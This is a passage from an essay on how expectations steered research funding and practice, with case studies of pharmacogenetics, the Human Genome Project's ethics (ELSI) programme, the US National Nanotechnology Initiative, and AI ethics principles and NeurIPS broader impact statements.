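The products that eventually appeared do not match the pattern of support. Of the 385 drugs that the American regulator licensed from 1998 to 2011, just over 10 percent had genetic or similar biological markers on their labels at approval, and only three were developed and approved together with a test. Most of the drugs with such markers on their labels were older, and the information was mainly meant to make them safer. By that measure, the vision that attracted less interest from big companies had made more progress. The expectation of new drugs may well have directed money within firms, but it could not remove the biological obstacles to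 developing them.

The promises have continued despite disappointment. Pincock reports in *Pharmacogenetics overhyped?* that Britain's Royal Society concluded the full benefits of pharmacogenetics were 15 to 20 years away. The Society blamed the delay largely on a shortage of researchers and poor international coordination, so even a report that criticised the hype contained a case for more investment. In 2026, *Pharmacogenomics and genetic ancestry* still called pharmacogenomics an "emerging field".

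### A result that specialists rejected

In 1995 researchers reported that patients with APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of developing Alzheimer's disease late in life, responded less well to the Alzheimer's drug tacrine. This looked like the kind of link that advocates of pharmacogenetics had promised, and it involved a common and frightening disease.

Later studies gave conflicting results. A test for APOE4 would also have told patients that they carried a risk factor for Alzheimer's, which their relatives might share. Hedgecoe (2006), in *Pharmacogenetics as Alien Science*, reports that most Alzheimer's specialists considered the finding scientifically defunct and ethically risky. A minority defended it and suspected that commercial interests had hidden its value. Yet review papers on pharmacogenetics kept citing the result as an example of what the field could do.

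Hedgecoe explains this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of a core set, the small group of experts directly involved in a scientific question. Its members knew how weak the result was. Many who cited it were scientists, including geneticists, pharmacologists and industry researchers, but they did not specialise in Alzheimer's disease. They needed examples to support a general claim about personalised medicine, and this one was easy to find in the literature. Hedgecoe calls the outcome an "alien science", an inaccurate picture that an outsider builds from publications without talking to the scientists involved.

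In this case, the people who kept the expectation alive were one step removed from the evidence, and according to the certainty trough, people at that distance are the most confident. A promise can therefore outlast its supporting evidence without anyone lying, because the specialists who reject a result and the reviewers who repeat it may seldom read each other's work.

The case is weaker evidence of what scientists then did. Hedgecoe's book draws on interviews with 66 people from 2001 to 2003, including 27 Alzheimer's specialists, nearly all of them in Britain. Such interviews can establish what specialists thought of the finding, but not whether a funder or a company started a project because of a review that cited it. Investors also had other examples to point to.

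The most famous of these was Herceptin, Roche's breast cancer drug, which works only in the 25 to 35 percent of patients whose tumours make too much of a protein called HER2. Roche paid for HER2 tests in Britain before regulators approved the drug, and this won over cancer specialists who had been slow to adopt testing. Tutton and Jamie note that some people do not count Herceptin as pharmacogenetics, because the test examines the tumour rather than the genes the patient was born with. If it does count, the most successful example of the new medicine owed much to free tests as well as persuasion.

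### When ethicists repeat the promise

In *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations*, Hedgecoe argues that ethicists writing about pharmacogenetics tended to help the technology along rather than slow it down with awkward questions. The study covers 52 English-language articles on the ethics of the field, 38 of them written or co-written by bioethicists. Twenty of those 38 contained an argument or a recommendation, and Hedgecoe judged that only 13 made more than a cursory case. The rest mostly surveyed issues that might arise. The share of articles that took a position did not grow over the decade, although later articles could have built on the first surveys.

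Scientists had usually raised the ethical issues before bioethicists did. The geneticist Arno Motulsky wrote about race, privacy and stigma in 1978. In 1999 Klaus Lindpaintner of Roche wrote about race and privacy, and three other scientists wrote about stigma. The first bioethicist in Hedgecoe's sample to raise these issues did so in 2000. Bioethicists introduced few topics of their own and seldom ranked the ones they took from scientists.

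Bioethicists also accepted many of the scientists' forecasts. A common ethical argument for pharmacogenetics was that harmful drug reactions injure many people. In support, bioethicists and the field's scientific promoters often cited a 1998 review of such reactions, which contained nothing about genetics. Research published in 2004 suggested that better prescribing could prevent about two-thirds of these reactions without any genetic test, but only one bioethicist in the sample cited it, and not to make that point. Some bioethicists were more enthusiastic than the industry. One wrote, "We are rapidly advancing towards the post-genomic era", while Lindpaintner, whose employer stood to profit, warned that "little substance is yet to be found" behind the talk of a revolution.

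Hedgecoe's explanation is that an ethicist who writes about a future technology needs it to arrive. If personalised medicine is a distant hope, its effect on insurance is not an urgent problem, and an article about that effect is harder to justify. The ethicist therefore tends to treat the technology as likely, and readers see the promoters' forecast repeated by someone who appears to be independent. Hedgecoe doesn't suggest a conspiracy, and the bioethicists' funding was too varied for money to be the obvious cause.

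He admits that the claim is contentious. The classification relies on broad judgements about how fully each article treated a topic, and it covers only one technology. A few bioethicists, such as Ruth Chadwick, were sceptical. Most importantly, the articles show that ethicists repeated the promise, but not that this persuaded anyone else. The sample also omits the reports of ethics commissions, which probably influence officials more than the articles do. One commission, Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, recommended promoting the appropriate use of pharmacogenetics in clinical trials and encouraging the collection of samples for later analysis. The advice may have been sound, but it gave companies an ethical reason to do research that many of them already wanted to do.

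### An answer at a press conference

In October 1988 James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, spoke to reporters as the new head of the Human Genome Project at the NIH. In answer to a question, he committed part of the project's budget to studying its effects on society. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) report in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* that a working group on ethics existed by January 1989 and that the first call for grant applications came out in March. The programme became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

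Some later accounts, such as *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers*, credit Congress with the idea. In *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, Juengst (1996), who ran the NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, calls this a common mistake. He recalls that the congressional subcommittee in charge of the money was as surprised and sceptical as the scientists. Two official studies had already discussed the project's ethical problems, but nobody had suggested that the project pay for work on them.

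The programme's share of the NIH genome budget started at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, had planned no such fund until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Gore said that "whether you set aside the money or not will be a signal" of how seriously people should take the department. It then contributed 3 percent. In 1993 Congress required the NIH's genome centre to spend at least 5 percent on ethical and legal issues. By the end of the 1999 financial year the two agencies had spent more than $76 million between them. The requirement still applies to the grants budget of the centre's successor, and ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives the 2023 sum as $23.53 million.

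This is unusually good evidence that a public statement created a line of funding. Watson named a purpose in his answer, the money followed within months, and there had been no earlier plan to provide it. The main qualification is that Watson could commit the money himself, so his statement was also a management decision. He might have made the same decision in private, although it would then have been easier to drop when senior colleagues objected. Public unease about genetics also helps to explain why the idea survived. People remembered forced sterilisation in America and Nazi eugenics, and had good reason to fear what governments, employers and insurers would do with genetic information.

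By September 1991 the NIH had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences. The researchers studied discrimination by insurers and employers, privacy, genetic counselling, the history of eugenics, and how doctors should introduce tests for diseases they could not yet treat. One grantee, the lawyer George Annas, drafted a law on genetic privacy. An advisory group that reviewed the grants in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among them, and suggested that the NIH's standard type of grant might be the reason. If so, both the stated topics and the type of grant affected what people studied.

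### Beside the science or inside it

At an early workshop, somebody asked the geneticist Eric Lander whether the Human Genome Project would distort research in molecular biology. Lander replied, "It is much more likely to distort research in bioethics."

The evidence mostly supports him. *Adapt or perish?* describes how the NIH suddenly became the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. Similar programmes followed in Canada, Europe and South Korea, and Dolan and colleagues count thousands of articles and books by ELSI scholars. Some of these scholars would have written about genetics anyway, since the subject was in the news. But a guaranteed budget that grows with spending on genome research gives people a reason to build careers on the ethics of genetics, whether or not it is the most pressing problem in medicine. Juengst concedes that the programme could distort the bioethics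 agenda in this way, but argues that genome scientists had no duty to prevent it.

There is less evidence that the programme changed genetics. Juengst considers its greatest practical success to be its work on how scientists should conduct genome research, which was not on the original agenda. This is the best claim for an effect on research practice, but Juengst had helped to run the programme, and his claim concerns how scientists carried out studies more than which studies they chose. Ethicists also began to work more closely with scientists. In *NHGRI's Intramural Ethics Experiment*, Green describes an Office of Genome Ethics that the NIH's genome centre set up within its own research division in 1995. Later, ELSI researchers often joined large genome projects as partners. These arrangements gave ethicists the opportunity to influence experiments, but they do not show that any experiment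 changed.

Other observers saw a gap between the two groups. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* cites a 1996 commentary in *Science* that recorded complaints about the programme's "blurry mandate" and its distance from the applications of the science. The advisory group of 2000 reported that some scientists remained indifferent or even hostile to ELSI research. American lawmakers later took a different approach to nanotechnology, requiring by law that social concerns be integrated into the research itself.

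Critics of genome research thought the distance was deliberate. They believed the programme bought off potential opponents and used ethical debate as cover while the project gathered speed. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, refused to apply for the money to keep its independence. Watson later gave the critics some support when he said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked." The programme's founding rationale also took the value of genome research for granted. Grantees could study how to use genetic knowledge responsibly, but the programme was not the place to ask whether the project deserved its billions.

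A dispute in 1996 showed another limit to the ELSI working group's independence. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a collection of essays on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to have limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, the sociologist who stood in for Andrews, objected to spending 95 percent of the budget on the science and 5 percent on its consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?" By 1997 the working group no longer existed.

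Some supporters of genome research disliked the programme for the opposite reason. At a meeting in 1990, Watson told the directors of the NIH institutes that the cat was already out of the bag, since the public was worried about genetics anyway. A senior official replied, "But why inflate the cat? Why put the cat on TV?" Doctors already used other tests that could reveal a risk before they could do much about it, so it was not obvious why genetics needed so many ethicists of its own. A large programme on the dangers of genetic knowledge may alarm the public, but if Hedgecoe is right, it also leads people to expect that the knowledge is coming and will be powerful.

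In defence, Juengst argues that both sets of critics underestimated the value of a standing community of experts. A commission disbands after writing its report, whereas scholars with steady funding can follow the science and respond to unforeseen problems, as they did with the conduct of genome research. Juengst thought this would work only while the scholars remained independent, and warned in the same essay that the project's leaders were weakening the arrangement by making it more like an ordinary commission. Benowitz (2014), in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment*, presents the institute's own argument that ethicists and scientists can work as partners because the same agency pays both. A scientist's support for laws against genetic discrimination still counts even if the motive is self-interested, such as keeping volunteers willing to give DNA.

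The NIH paid for a great deal of ethics research, so the programme was not only for show, and this was not a case of decoupling. The charge is more plausible for the laboratories, since a separate unit with its own budget can let everyone else carry on as before. The new funding and specialists are well documented, but there is no good documentation of a change in which experiments geneticists chose to run. Such a change would be hard to detect, because by October 1990, when the project officially began, new genome programmes elsewhere were routinely adding ethics work, which left few similar laboratories without it for comparison.

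## Nanotechnology: a funded label and a legal duty to consider society

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Familiar materials this small may become stronger, change colour or conduct electricity better. The word now covers work in chemistry, physics, materials science, electronics and medicine, but it first became famous for a much narrower and more ambitious idea.

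The idea came from the American engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book described what became known as molecular manufacturing. Tiny machines would build products by putting molecules in place one at a time, and some of these machines might build copies of themselves. Drexler's Foresight Institute held conferences and attracted followers. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, recall that nobody else had a grand vision for research at this scale. (Rip also co-wrote the study of membrane technology.)

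Most scientists who already worked at the nanoscale saw no need for the word "nanotechnology" and were content to call their subject materials science or chemistry. In 1986 the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, won a share of the Nobel Prize in physics. Rip and Voß found no mention of nanotechnology in the press release or in the winners' speech, which placed the work in surface science. People began to list the prize as a milestone of nanotechnology only later.

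### A national programme and its budget

Staff from several American agencies began meeting in November 1996 to compare their plans for nanoscale research. Mihail Roco, who advised the National Science Foundation (NSF) on the subject, brought these efforts together and promoted the idea that they would lead to a third industrial revolution. In 1999 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, told a House committee that scientists sensed a "golden new era", and asked for somebody bold enough to "put a flag in the ground". In early 2000, President Clinton's budget proposal for the following year made nanotechnology a federal initiative, the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

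The sums below for 1997 and 2000 come from Fisher and Mahajan's *Contradictory intent?* (2006). Those for 2001 to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, and later sums come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

| Financial year | US federal funding for nanotechnology ($ million) |
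|---|---|
| 1997 | 116 |
| 2000 | 270 |
| 2001 | 464 |
| 2005 | 1,200 |
| 2010 | 1,913 |
| 2015 (estimate) | 1,488 |
| 2024 | 2,248 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449 |

The total since 2001, including the 2026 request, is nearly $47 billion. Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 sum was lower than the 2010 sum.

Funding had already more than doubled between 1997 and 2000, so the initiative did not start the growth. But growth had slowed to 6 percent in 2000, and on Fisher and Mahajan's figures it then jumped to 56 percent in 2001 and 65 percent in 2002. The jump is good evidence that the initiative brought in money, but weak evidence about the effect of rhetoric, because the rhetoric and the money came together when Clinton announced the initiative in a budget.

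Funding abroad is easier to attribute to the American example. Scientists in other countries pointed to the initiative when they asked for funds, and their governments compared budgets and argued that they must not fall behind. Roco counted at least 30 countries with national programmes or activities by 2003. Rip and Voß call this a funding race and note that no race to innovate accompanied it.

The American totals can change even when the research does not. The initiative has no central fund. Each agency plans its own budget, and officials add up whatever the agencies count as nanotechnology. NASA's figures for 2024 to 2026 include work by its Science Mission Directorate that the agency had not reported before. The Defense Department's figure fell from $426 million in 2012 to $170 million in 2013, which accounts for most of the drop in the national total that year. The figures alone don't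 show whether the department cut its research or changed what it counted.

Researchers changed their vocabulary quickly. Institutes put nanotechnology into their names, as a few had begun to do before 2000. Publishers had launched 18 journals in the field by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Fisher and Mahajan report that references to the subject in scientific journals rose from about 3,500 in 1997 to an estimated 10,000 in 2002. They also quote a journalist's remark that materials scientists and organic chemists "have transmuted into nanotechnologists". Baird, who edited the journal *Techné*, and the editor of *Hyle* wrote in a joint editorial that some fifteen years earlier, people would have classed the production of new materials at the nanometre scale as synthetic chemistry or materials science.

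These counts, like the membrane headings in *Chemical Abstracts*, rise whenever a chemist adopts the new word. Some of the growth would also have happened anyway, because new microscopes and the discovery in the 1980s of hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes had given scientists good reasons to work at this scale.

### How the original goal lost its place

Chemists could ignore what Drexler meant by "nanotechnology" as long as little money depended on the word. After 2000, it mattered a great deal who could use it. *Bounding an emerging technology*, a study of the dispute between Drexler and Smalley, describes deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology as a highly political choice that affects funding, legislation and public support.

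Smalley acknowledged that Drexler's vision had inspired him but became a prominent critic of it. Mainstream scientists began calling molecular manufacturing science fiction, and in 2003 Smalley and Drexler debated publicly whether it was feasible. Drexler replied that the mainstream work was superficial and that his own was the real nanotechnology, but Rip and Voß judge that he lost. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) examines the same boundary between science and fiction, which scientists drew after first using the futurists' movement.

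A dispute over feasibility only partly explains why a field that had gathered around one goal spent its money on others. Grodal and O'Mahony (2017), in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, followed five communities from 1986 to 2005 and examined what happened after they joined forces. An ambitious goal can unite people who want different things, because at first they only have to support it in words. Once there is money to spend, their separate interests begin to matter. A scientist wants to pay for experiments that are already possible, a company needs something to sell, and an official needs results to show before the next budget. Such short-term aims displaced molecular manufacturing, even though its larger promise had helped attract the support.

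*Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) describes the process as a change in the field's boundaries. Futurists and government officials formed the field's core, and at first both groups favoured a broad definition because it brought in money and prestige. The money then attracted service providers, entrepreneurs and scientists, who also claimed to belong, and some of them stretched the definition further to make the field grow. The core groups then tried to narrow the field because its breadth threatened their identity and their access to resources.

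This is a persuasive account of how people can use one promise to raise money for something else. But it treats molecular manufacturing as the goal of the whole field, and many of the chemists and physicists who later called themselves nanotechnologists had never adopted that goal, so they lost nothing when it disappeared. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, funders also had a sound scientific reason to pass over Drexler's programme. Self-interest and scientific doubt would both have led to the same choice of projects, and we cannot tell from the history of one field which mattered more.

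### What companies did with the word

The new money made the label attractive to companies as well. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley studied whether the firms that used it could do nanotechnology. Between 2004 and 2006 they interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms in North America and northern Europe. More than three-quarters of the firms were start-ups. The researchers picked about a third of the firms at random from nanotechnology directories and found the rest through referrals, so someone had already linked each firm to the field.

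To measure technical capability, Granqvist and colleagues checked each firm's products and technology against websites, annual reports, patents and other public documents. A firm qualified if its technology reached the range of 1 to 100 nanometres. They admit that this limit is arbitrary, but it is the most widely accepted one. Only 31 of the 51 firms qualified.

The executives dealt with the label in three ways. Just over a third claimed it, for example by putting "nano" in the company's name or calling it a nanotechnology firm. About a quarter disassociated themselves from it, and some of these asked directories to remove their entries. Almost 40 percent hedged, either by using the word only with some audiences or by rejecting it in conversation while still appearing at nanotechnology conferences. "We can play the nano card as we see fit," said one founder, who used her company's full name,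 which contained "nano", when she wanted some excitement and its initials when she did not.

A firm's capability in nanotechnology explained surprisingly little of this. Among executives whose firms had the capability, 46 percent claimed the label, and the other 54 percent hedged or distanced themselves from it. Among those whose firms lacked it, 25 percent claimed the label and 46 percent hedged. Overall, 61 percent of executives chose a strategy that did not consistently match what their firm could do.

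Executives of capable firms were nearly twice as likely to claim the label, but a statistical test found no significant relationship between capability and strategy (chi-square of 2.56 with two degrees of freedom). If capability had no influence, differences at least this large would turn up by chance about 28 percent of the time. The test does not rule out a relationship, because with only 59 people in the sample it could easily miss a real difference of this size. Granqvist and colleagues conclude that capability probably contributes to the choice but does not fully explain it.

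Outsiders did no better at matching the label to the technology. Executives reported that investors, consultants or journalists had called their firm a nanotechnology company at 65 percent of firms with the capability and 62 percent of those without it. In earlier research, Woolley had found that only 298 of 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories had the relevant capabilities, so using the directories to measure the industry would have overstated its size more than fivefold.

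The executives explained their decisions about the word "nano" by how they expected other people to react. They asked themselves whether the word had a clear meaning, whether they could use it without looking dishonest, and whether it would help them raise money or stand out. Most thought it helped firms get resources, and even an executive who avoided the label believed that "investors will invest in everything that has the word 'nano' in it". Others worried that investors would conclude from the word that the firm had no product, or that the excitement would collapse and damage the reputation of everyone who had used it.

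One chief executive said that his company had made the same kinds of products for 50 years and had recently started calling itself a nanotechnology firm, because "nanotechnology is exactly what we do". This is relabelling, though the new label may be accurate. The interviews offer much less evidence about whether other companies changed their research to fit the name. Grodal and Granqvist (2014), in *Great Expectations*, do find that people's emotional responses to talk about nanotechnology helped them decide whether to take part in the field, and influencing who joins a field can amount to redirecting its research.

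### Institutions that outlasted the excitement

Rip and Voß accept that nanotechnology is an umbrella term that scientists used to get funds for whatever they wanted to study. But they think the term may also, over time, help create the field it names. A renamed institute hires people and buys equipment, and a new journal gives chemists and physicists a place to read one another's work. Rip and Voß expected such investments to remain after the hype had passed.

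They also argue that the influence began to run in the other direction. In the early years, the label protected scientists who wanted to follow their own interests, but by the late 2000s politicians wanted something in return for the funding. The Dutch research consortium NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, had described its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to present a large part of its work in terms of energy, water, health and food, and came under political pressure to spend 15 percent of its budget on research related to risks. The promise of applications had become a requirement, much as van Lente had observed at Akzo. Scientists can easily describe a project in terms of water without changing what they do in the laboratory. It is harder to meet a spending requirement through wording alone, although the phrase "directly or indirectly related"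 to risk left the Dutch scientists some room for interpretation.

Later events mostly support the prediction. Venture capitalists began to withdraw by the end of the 2000s, but the US government still spent over $2 billion on nanotechnology in 2024. It also maintained networks of laboratories where outside researchers could use costly instruments. In 2025 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that Congress rename the programme the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure and concentrate on renewing these facilities.

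The reasons for the spending have changed more than the institutions. Rip and Voß noticed a turn to "green nanotechnology" as a way to win back investors and the public. The National Science and Technology Council now justifies the programme mainly by its contribution to priorities such as artificial intelligence, quantum science and semiconductors. Work on small electronic components fits all three justifications well, so a researcher in the field could have kept the same subject throughout. The large cut proposed for 2026 suggests that a new justification does not always protect a budget.

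### Congress asks for social concerns inside the research

In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which the House had passed by 405 votes to 19 and the Senate unanimously. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies and listed eleven activities for the national programme. *Legislating the Laboratory?* (Phelps and Fisher, 2011) sorts these into seven technical activities, three economic ones and one concerned with society.

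That last activity was unusual. The United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2011) requires the programme to ensure that people consider ethical, legal, environmental and other appropriate societal concerns while they develop the technology. Congress named the enhancement of human intelligence and the development of "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" as two such concerns. It did so twenty years before governments set up institutes for AI safety.

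Congress specified four ways to meet the duty. The programme had to fund research on social concerns, require its new interdisciplinary centres to address them, hold regular public discussions, and combine research on these concerns with the technical work. The last requirement went further than the genome project's ethics programme, which critics had thought too distant from the science. But Congress qualified it with "insofar as possible", which made it hard to enforce.

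Lawmakers had several motives. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in 2000 that self-replicating machines or superior AI might threaten human survival, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* had depicted a swarm of murderous nanomachines. Campaigners compared nanoparticles with asbestos. Officials also remembered how public opposition had hurt nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Six days after the signing, a senior Commerce Department official said the government must address legitimate ethical issues early "as a business proposition".

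The same act ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. It also ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into structures, which is a more conventional idea than Drexler's programmable machines. The futurists' ideas remained in the law as possible dangers while mainstream scientists were excluding them from the research programme.

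Fisher and Mahajan argue that the act left a conflict unresolved. It required agencies to speed up the deployment of nanotechnology and also to let social concerns influence its development, which may mean slowing down. They thought the second requirement could radically change American science policy if agencies took it seriously.

The NSF then funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Research on physical risks progressed more slowly. A 2006 National Research Council review found very little published research on how manufactured nanomaterials affect health and the environment, and two years later the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the government's plan for such research had no real strategy. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, complained of "a continuing disparity"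 between the initiative's words and its actions. This is a charge of decoupling, though the decoupling was only partial, since a small amount of the research did exist.

In 2024, "responsible development" received $53.9 million, or 2.4 percent of the nanotechnology budget. The request for 2026 was $15.5 million, about 1 percent. That would be a cut of 71 percent in two years, compared with 36 percent for nanotechnology as a whole. The legal duty to consider society has not changed, but it sets no minimum share of the budget, as Congress did when it reserved 5 percent for ethics in the genome programme.

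### An observer in a nanomaterials company

An observer in the laboratory may be able to tell whether scientists think about society when they choose a material or plan an experiment, which a budget cannot show. Phelps and Fisher report on a small Colorado company under the pseudonym Rocky Mountain Nanomaterials. It had grown out of university research and made new materials with a patented process. Its staff was four scientists with doctorates, an operations manager and two founding executives.

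An observer studied the company from April to August 2009, interviewing two of the scientists individually every week and attending the weekly project review. The observer took notes, recorded many of the interviews and collected documents. The interviews often used a four-part outline of a research decision to help the scientists set out what had influenced them. Phelps and Fisher then analysed part of this material, sorting each influence as internal or external to the company, and as technical or "societal", their term for anything not technical.

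They found four kinds of societal influence: economics, intellectual property, relations with the university, and environment, health and safety. Economics came up far more often than the others. Patents and university ties also mattered largely for economic reasons, because patents kept competitors out and the university was a useful partner. Safety was the only subject every participant mentioned. When a new opportunity required hydrazine, a toxic chemical found in rocket fuel, the group discussed how to handle it, and one member agreed to ask the largest producer about standard practice. Another worried that the carbon in one application might overheat and catch fire.

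The scientists also talked about being green, usually in connection with funding. Colorado and the federal government were both promoting a green economy at the time, and investors and customers were interested too. "We can raise money with green," one researcher said. Another participant thought carbon credits might be a "cash cow". Official language clearly affected which opportunities the company considered, but it came with the prospect of money, and judging by the researcher's remark, the money almost certainly mattered more. The same language could also be used against a project. At a review meeting, somebody asked of one green energy opportunity, "How green is it when it uses nasty precursors?"

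The 2003 act itself is harder to detect in these conversations. Phelps and Fisher do not report anyone at the company citing it, and its duties fell on the federal programme, not directly on private companies. Its clearest connection with the laboratory was the observer, who was there as part of a publicly funded project that responded to the act's call to combine social and technical research.

That project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, placed ten doctoral students in 20 laboratories in ten countries for studies of about four months each. The NSF funded the programme, and the nanotechnology and society centre at Arizona State ran it. Its method is based on the timing of laboratory decisions, which come after politicians have authorised the research but before regulators and customers deal with the results. Scientists can still change the work fairly easily at this stage.

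The method is meant to work in three steps. First, social and economic factors already influence scientists' decisions, whether or not the scientists notice. Regular conversations with an observer then make them aware of these factors and of their own part in a larger system. Finally, they use that awareness to make the same decision deliberately or to make a different one, and only a different decision would count as redirection.

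At Rocky Mountain Nanomaterials, the published analysis gives evidence mainly of the first two steps. The scientists seldom raised questions of power, choice or who would benefit unless the observer did. Phelps and Fisher think these questions did not occur to the scientists as part of a technical decision, and that the scientists were not avoiding them. The scientists were willing to discuss the questions once the observer raised them, and over the months the conversations widened from single decisions to the industry, the market and society. The analysis does not identify an experiment that the company changed as a result. Phelps and Fisher were not testing for such a change, and they cite some signs of success from earlier laboratory visits of the same type.

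A start-up that depends on its next grant or customer is likely to talk about money, so the dominance of economics may reflect the concerns of small companies more than those of nanotechnology. A university group with five years of secure funding could well talk about other things. Phelps and Fisher also counted how often people mentioned a subject, which is an uncertain guide to its importance, because one serious safety problem can stop a project even if people mention revenue far more often. They describe the analysis as limited and leave open whether the act's two aims, speed and responsibility, compete or coexist.

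The other 19 laboratory studies could show whether the same pattern appears where money is less pressing. But the scientists knew that an observer was listening for social concerns, so they may have mentioned safety more often than usual. The studies cannot fully correct for this, because the natural control, a similar laboratory without an observer, would have nobody to record what its scientists said.

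## AI ethics: principles, company teams and compulsory impact statements

From about 2016, governments, companies and professional bodies published many sets of principles for ethical AI. In most, they asked developers to make their systems fair, transparent and accountable. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found 63 sets. Most of these principles were voluntary, whereas the American nanotechnology act had at least placed a duty on a federal programme. Critics soon called the principles toothless and vague.

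*Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics* (Kerr, Barry and Kelleher, 2020) applies the sociology of expectations to this wave. Kerr, Barry and Kelleher collected 41 documents that consultancies, research agencies, professional associations, whistle-blowers and others had published since 2011 in the European Union, Britain and Ireland. They chose the documents for their relevance to the theory, so the sample cannot show how common any view was. The project also included a 2017 survey of 164 visitors to an exhibition on AI at a Dublin science gallery.

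The documents discussed ethics more after a series of scandals, including Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about state surveillance. The consultancy McKinsey treated ethics as a "soft skill" in 2011, but by 2016 it was warning of "thorny ethical and societal questions". In late 2018 the European Commission released draft guidelines for "trustworthy AI", based on the work of 52 experts.

Kerr and colleagues use MacKenzie's distinction between "generic" performativity, in which people adopt a theory or a way of talking without changing what they do, and "effective" performativity, in which their practice changes. Kerr and colleagues conclude that ethics guidelines were generic at best. In their view, the guidelines reassured investors and the public and helped to "assuage and deflect critique and regulation".

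The documents support the claim about reassurance better than the claim that practice stayed the same. None of the consultants' reports explained how to deal with a specific ethical problem, but Kerr and colleagues did not watch developers at work. They point out that a 76-page manual for data-mining projects mentions ethics only once, but the manual dates from 2000, long before the principles. Over two-thirds of the gallery visitors thought AI could be designed ethically, which fits the idea of a shared expectation, though three-quarters of the visitors were aged 18 to 34 and most had degrees.

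In Britain, some funding for research on AI ethics followed the talk. The new Ada Lovelace Institute had £5 million over five years to study the ethics of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, added a research group on data ethics. These sums were small beside the £90 million or so that the government gave the Turing Institute as a whole, and nobody reserved a fixed share for ethics as the American genome project had done. Ireland had no significant public programme on the subject by 2020, despite similar official enthusiasm for AI.

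### The NeurIPS impact statement

In early 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, "both positive and negative". The rule came with no funding, so it is a better test than most of the earlier cases of whether language itself affects research. Authors still had a practical reason to comply, because the section was compulsory and a NeurIPS paper can help a career.

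Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, explain that reviewers had to check whether the impact statement was adequate, but the organisers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers.

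*Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 13 of more than 9,400 submissions reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some had to rewrite the impact statement, and others had to remove a problematic dataset, which changed the research itself.

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words, and the shortest statements consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of its authors had worked mainly on these questions.

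| Subject area | Accepted papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something, even though the rules made it easy not to. Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. On average, each statement used words related to "positive" 4.6 times and words related to "negative" 3.6 times, a measure Ashurst and colleagues call crude.

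Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements more closely. Ashurst and colleagues report that 24 percent of these discussed bias, 21 percent robustness and reliability, 19 percent privacy, 10 percent the environment and 6 percent labour. Some authors mentioned no negative effects, and others wrote only about effects on their own technical field. The most common topics were already well established in machine learning, so many authors may simply have repeated concerns their colleagues already had.

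*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an online survey of 50 researchers, 74 percent of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those who submitted spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and more than three-quarters believed it did not affect the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made them think about consequences. Because the respondents were few and volunteered, the survey is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one was.

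Authors wrote the impact statement after finishing the research, so it could affect how they described the project but hardly the question they had asked. Any effect on research content would have to appear in their next project. Neither the collections of statements nor the survey covered this later work, or compared these authors with people who submitted to a conference that didn't require a statement.

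### From a statement to a checklist

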